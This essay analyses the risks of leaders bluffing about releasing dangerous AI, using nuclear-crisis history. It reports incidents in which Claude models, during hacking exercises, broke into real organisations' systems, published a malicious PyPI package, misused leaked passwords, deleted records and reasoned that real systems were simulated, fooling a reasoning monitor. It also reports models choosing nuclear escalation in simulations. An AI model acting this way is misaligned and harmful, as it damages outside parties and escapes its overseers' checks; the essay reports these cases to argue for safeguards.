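On October 25, 1962, with American forces on alert over Cuba, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms then sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during the alert, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

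The faulty wiring had been harmless until the alert put nuclear-armed aircraft at Volk Field and gave their pilots reason to believe the alarm. Nixon's 1969 alert created similar dangers, as bombers carrying nuclear weapons refuelled in the air. With AI, raising readiness might mean connecting a system to live networks, giving it passwords, or shortening the time people have to approve its actions. A mistake that did no harm in an isolated laboratory could then affect the outside world.

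None of these nuclear accidents caused a war, partly because people had time to notice the mistake. An AI system working inside a computer network might give people less time, though how much less would depend on the system and on who was monitoring it.

### Rivals that attack or copy

If a government pretends to be reckless, rivals may believe it and strike first, as Schelling's model of surprise attack predicts. With AI, expecting an attack could itself lead to a release, because a government that feared sabotage might copy its system to other sites or use it before a rival could destroy it.

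Iran's experience is the best recent evidence that displaying a dangerous programme can invite attack. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had a threshold capability: it could have built a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but had not done so. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iranian leaders concluded that continuing to show off the programme might provoke an attack rather than deter one. They tried to lower tensions while quietly moving closer to a weapon. Israel and later the United States attacked anyway, so the programme itself may have mattered more than how much Iran talked about it. A leader who bluffs about having a dangerous AI system might still invite an attack, but Iran's case cannot show that because its programme was real.

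Other governments may instead copy the recklessness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races to build AGI makes its opponents more likely to race, and that racers give up some safety for speed. So a leader might keep control of their own AI and still cause a disaster by frightening a rival into releasing a system with fewer safeguards.

Sagan saw a similar danger in American nuclear threats. He argued that they encourage other states to develop nuclear weapons and adopt similar doctrines. They may also make other states more likely to use chemical or biological weapons by accident, without authorisation or after a false warning. He acknowledged that nobody could measure how strongly American doctrine influences any particular country. Governments in an arms race also have other motives, such as money and military power, so a rival's pose of recklessness may add little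 to their motivation.

### Officials who take the pose seriously

When a leader acts reckless to influence a foreign opponent, the leader's own officials see it too. In 1170 Henry II of England raged in front of his court about Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and four knights then killed Becket. Henry's exact words are uncertain, and he denied wanting the murder. Officials who hear a president say that safeguards are for cowards might likewise loosen them without waiting for an order.

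The Gulf War is a milder modern example. Bush was careful to keep his hints vague, but other American officials made stronger statements that suggested nuclear retaliation. Sagan added in *Correspondence*, a later defence of his argument, that some civilian and military leaders had since said the United States would use nuclear weapons after a chemical or biological attack, when official policy was only that it might. In 1969 some commanders carried out alert orders more vigorously than the White House intended. These officials and commanders went further than policy called for, but none launched a weapon.

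Delegation makes misunderstandings more dangerous. After Khamenei was killed in 2026, RUSI's *Trump's Iran doom spiral* quoted an assessment that Iran's security forces had prepared for the loss of their leader and could respond decisively, but that there was a risk if provincial field commanders faced mounting pressure and confusion. If a government had given its commanders control of an AI system, the same pressure and confusion could leave it unable to call the system off.

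Pretending to be reckless may also drive away the people most likely to object. A leader who wants to seem reckless has a reason to dismiss cautious officials, because they make the act less convincing. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", although again his purpose was speed. The Carnegie Endowment has published a warning that if resignations over AI continue, the people most concerned about its risks will have no part in deciding its future.

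Subordinates can also hold a leader back. Laird argued against escalation in 1969 and kept his job. Officials are probably more likely to restrain a leader, and less likely to become reckless themselves, if they can disagree without being punished.

### A leader with little left to lose

A government losing a war may find a gamble on AI worthwhile, and so may a leader who expects to lose power and face prison or death. Suppose a president counts an AI catastrophe as a personal loss of 100 and a quiet retirement as a loss of 20. The president then has good reason to avoid any gamble with a substantial chance of catastrophe. But if losing power would mean execution, which the president counts as a loss of 95, releasing the AI is worthwhile even with a 10 percent chance of saving the regime and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss is only 90. The country would lose just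 as much as before, but its losses no longer affect the decision much.

Adolf Hitler came close to this position. On March 19, 1945, with defeat certain, he ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, transport and supplies, on which its people depended. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and many local officials obstructed the order. Hitler had stocks of nerve agents but did not use them on the battlefield, even at the end.

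In this way, a bluff can become a sincere threat without any change in the leader's character. A president might pretend not to care about catastrophe, provoke sanctions or a war, and end up with so little to lose that the pretence becomes true. Speer was able to resist because destroying a country's factories takes thousands of people, but a few officials with access to an AI system might be enough to release it.

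### AI that acts outside its instructions

Even if a leader orders only a limited demonstration, the AI may go further. Unlike a bomb, an AI agent that cannot reach its first target may look for another or try unexpected methods to achieve its goal.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is usual in such tests.

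In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to get money for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

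In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpreting real systems as simulated. Researchers reran the incident from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

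In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it realised the internet was real, though it usually carried on when researchers reran the situation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

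When Anthropic recreated the problem in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time. A monitor that looked for sabotage in the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

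An AI model can take unauthorised actions even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of such actions.

A government staging a show of recklessness would create some of the same conditions by turning off safeguards, giving a system a hostile task and perhaps leaving it running for hours. A demonstration meant to disable one company could then damage others, and the target could mistake this for deliberate escalation.

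The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI with its own aims might take over. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, never tried to hide what they had done and did not coordinate with other systems. They had also been told to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but a government threatening to release AI would be using it in an unusual way.

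### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A government might also use AI to advise on a crisis or handle part of it. Three studies from 2026 tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises.

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that escalated them beyond what the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident was told that the extra escalation was unintended.

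At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and an accident raised it to all-out war, much as Schelling feared.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it showed restraint, but won six of its eight games with a deadline by escalating sharply. Gemini came closest to playing the madman. In its reasoning, it described unpredictability as a useful tool, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won four of its 12 games, the worst record of the three models. Opponents backed down, reducing their level of force, after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

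The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated more in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The background story given to the models also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. With only 21 games, the differences between models are uncertain.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use when it asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers on escalation and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Adding sentences about a danger to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options about 4 to 8 percentage points more often. When asked the same escalation question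 five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians. Five models recommended a strike in most runs whatever the circumstances. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 90 percent of runs in English when its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. In Japanese, the figure for the losing side fell to 43 percent.

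| | *AI Arms and Influence* | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Task | Lead a nuclear power against another model over many turns | Recommend one course of action | Recommend the final move in a game |
| Amount of data | 21 games, 329 turns | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | 30 runs for each combination of model, situation and language |
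| Nuclear use | Tactical use in 95% of games | Under 2% of answers on escalation | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the combination |

The gap between 95 percent and under 2 percent comes at least partly from the tasks. One was a long contest that rewarded escalation, where using a nuclear weapon once in many turns was enough to count, and the other was a single request for advice. None of the studies shows how likely a model would be to recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, but they give a leader good reason not to rely on a model's restraint, since a deadline, the prospect of defeat or a change of language can alter it. This is a serious problem for a leader who is bluffing, because a bluff usually involves a deadline and may lead to the prospect of defeat.

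### Repeating the gamble

A small risk in one crisis becomes a large one if leaders keep taking it. The day before Trump's April 7 deadline, Goddard (2026), in *Is Trump About To Nuke Iran?*, quoted Garrett Graff's alarm that nobody could say "definitely no" to the question in the title. If ten crises each carried the 3 percent chance of disaster that Graff guessed for Iran, and the outcome of one did not affect the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be

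1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. After 23 such crises, a disaster would be slightly more likely than not. Nate Silver, whom Drezner quotes, made the same point without the arithmetic, writing that things "inevitably will go badly if we repeat the scenario often enough".

The 26 percent is only an illustration, because Graff's guess covered nuclear use "at some point", not the risk in each crisis. Crises are also not independent when the same leader is in charge. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that a leader is willing to cause a disaster and would do so in the first crisis, and a 97 percent chance that the leader is bluffing and never would. The total risk is then 3 percent whether there is one crisis or ten. Independence is a better assumption for accidents, which can happen even if the leader is bluffing. The risk might also fall as governments learn from each crisis, or rise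 as a leader has to take bigger steps to be believed.

Defenders of bluffing can reply that leaders have so far pulled back. Trump extended the ceasefire with Iran and said two days later, on April 23, that he would not use a nuclear weapon. "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody," he said (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). Nixon and Khrushchev also stopped short of the disasters they had threatened. This is good evidence that most leaders who make such threats do not want to carry them out.

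The record of past nuclear threats is weak evidence that such threats are safe. None of the 19 crises in which Sechser and Fuhrmann found nuclear threats ended in nuclear use. If each had carried a 3 percent risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear use in all 19 would have been 56 percent. Even a 15 percent risk would produce such a record about one time in twenty. *AI Arms and Influence* points out that the record may have survivorship bias, because people can study only the crises that the world survived. Pulling back may also be less effective with AI, since a leader who changes their mind cannot recall a system that others have copied.

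### What reduces the risk

Requiring a second person's consent before release protects against a leader's desperation or sudden anger. If a leader would wrongly order a release in 10 percent of crises, and an independent official would refuse four out of five of those orders, the risk falls to 2 percent. It falls much less if the leader can replace the official with someone more obedient. Silver described Trump's advisers as mostly too afraid to challenge him, and such advisers would add little protection. The second person therefore needs a position from which the leader can't dismiss them, perhaps in a legislature or a court, and enough technical help to judge what the system might do.

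Shared authority, like most safeguards, also makes a threat of release less believable, so a leader who wants to look mad will resist it. For a government, going without such safeguards usually isn't worth the extra risk, because these threats have won little leverage.

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises rule out the automated launch systems that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. But a person can make the final decision and still depend on AI for the warning, the assessment of the enemy and the list of options. Rules on human control would be stronger if they also gave decision-makers enough time to question the AI's output and other sources to check it against.

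Outside verification matters because the organisation running a system may misunderstand what went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It has since given METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to records and staff for an investigation that will initially last eight weeks. Governments would be less willing to give such access to military systems, but they could still let inspectors confirm that particular safeguards were in place. This would reassure rivals more than a leader's word.

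Private channels help most after an accident. In Payne's simulation, only the side that had escalated by mistake knew it was a mistake. A direct line between governments would at least let that side explain, and the AI safety channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could serve this purpose. The other side would be more likely to believe the explanation if it came from a leader known for caution. If it had been told for months that the leader was mad, it might take the explanation for another trick.

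Sagan's remedy for the commitment trap was to make only threats a president would be willing to carry out. He wanted the United States to promise a prompt and devastating conventional response to chemical or biological attacks instead of hinting at a nuclear one. A government could likewise threaten sanctions or ordinary military action and make no threats involving AI.

The loser also needs a way out. In October 1962 Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. These promises gave Khrushchev something in return for retreating, and the secrecy spared Kennedy a public concession on Turkey. But Khrushchev could not boast about the secret promise, and his colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him from power two years later.
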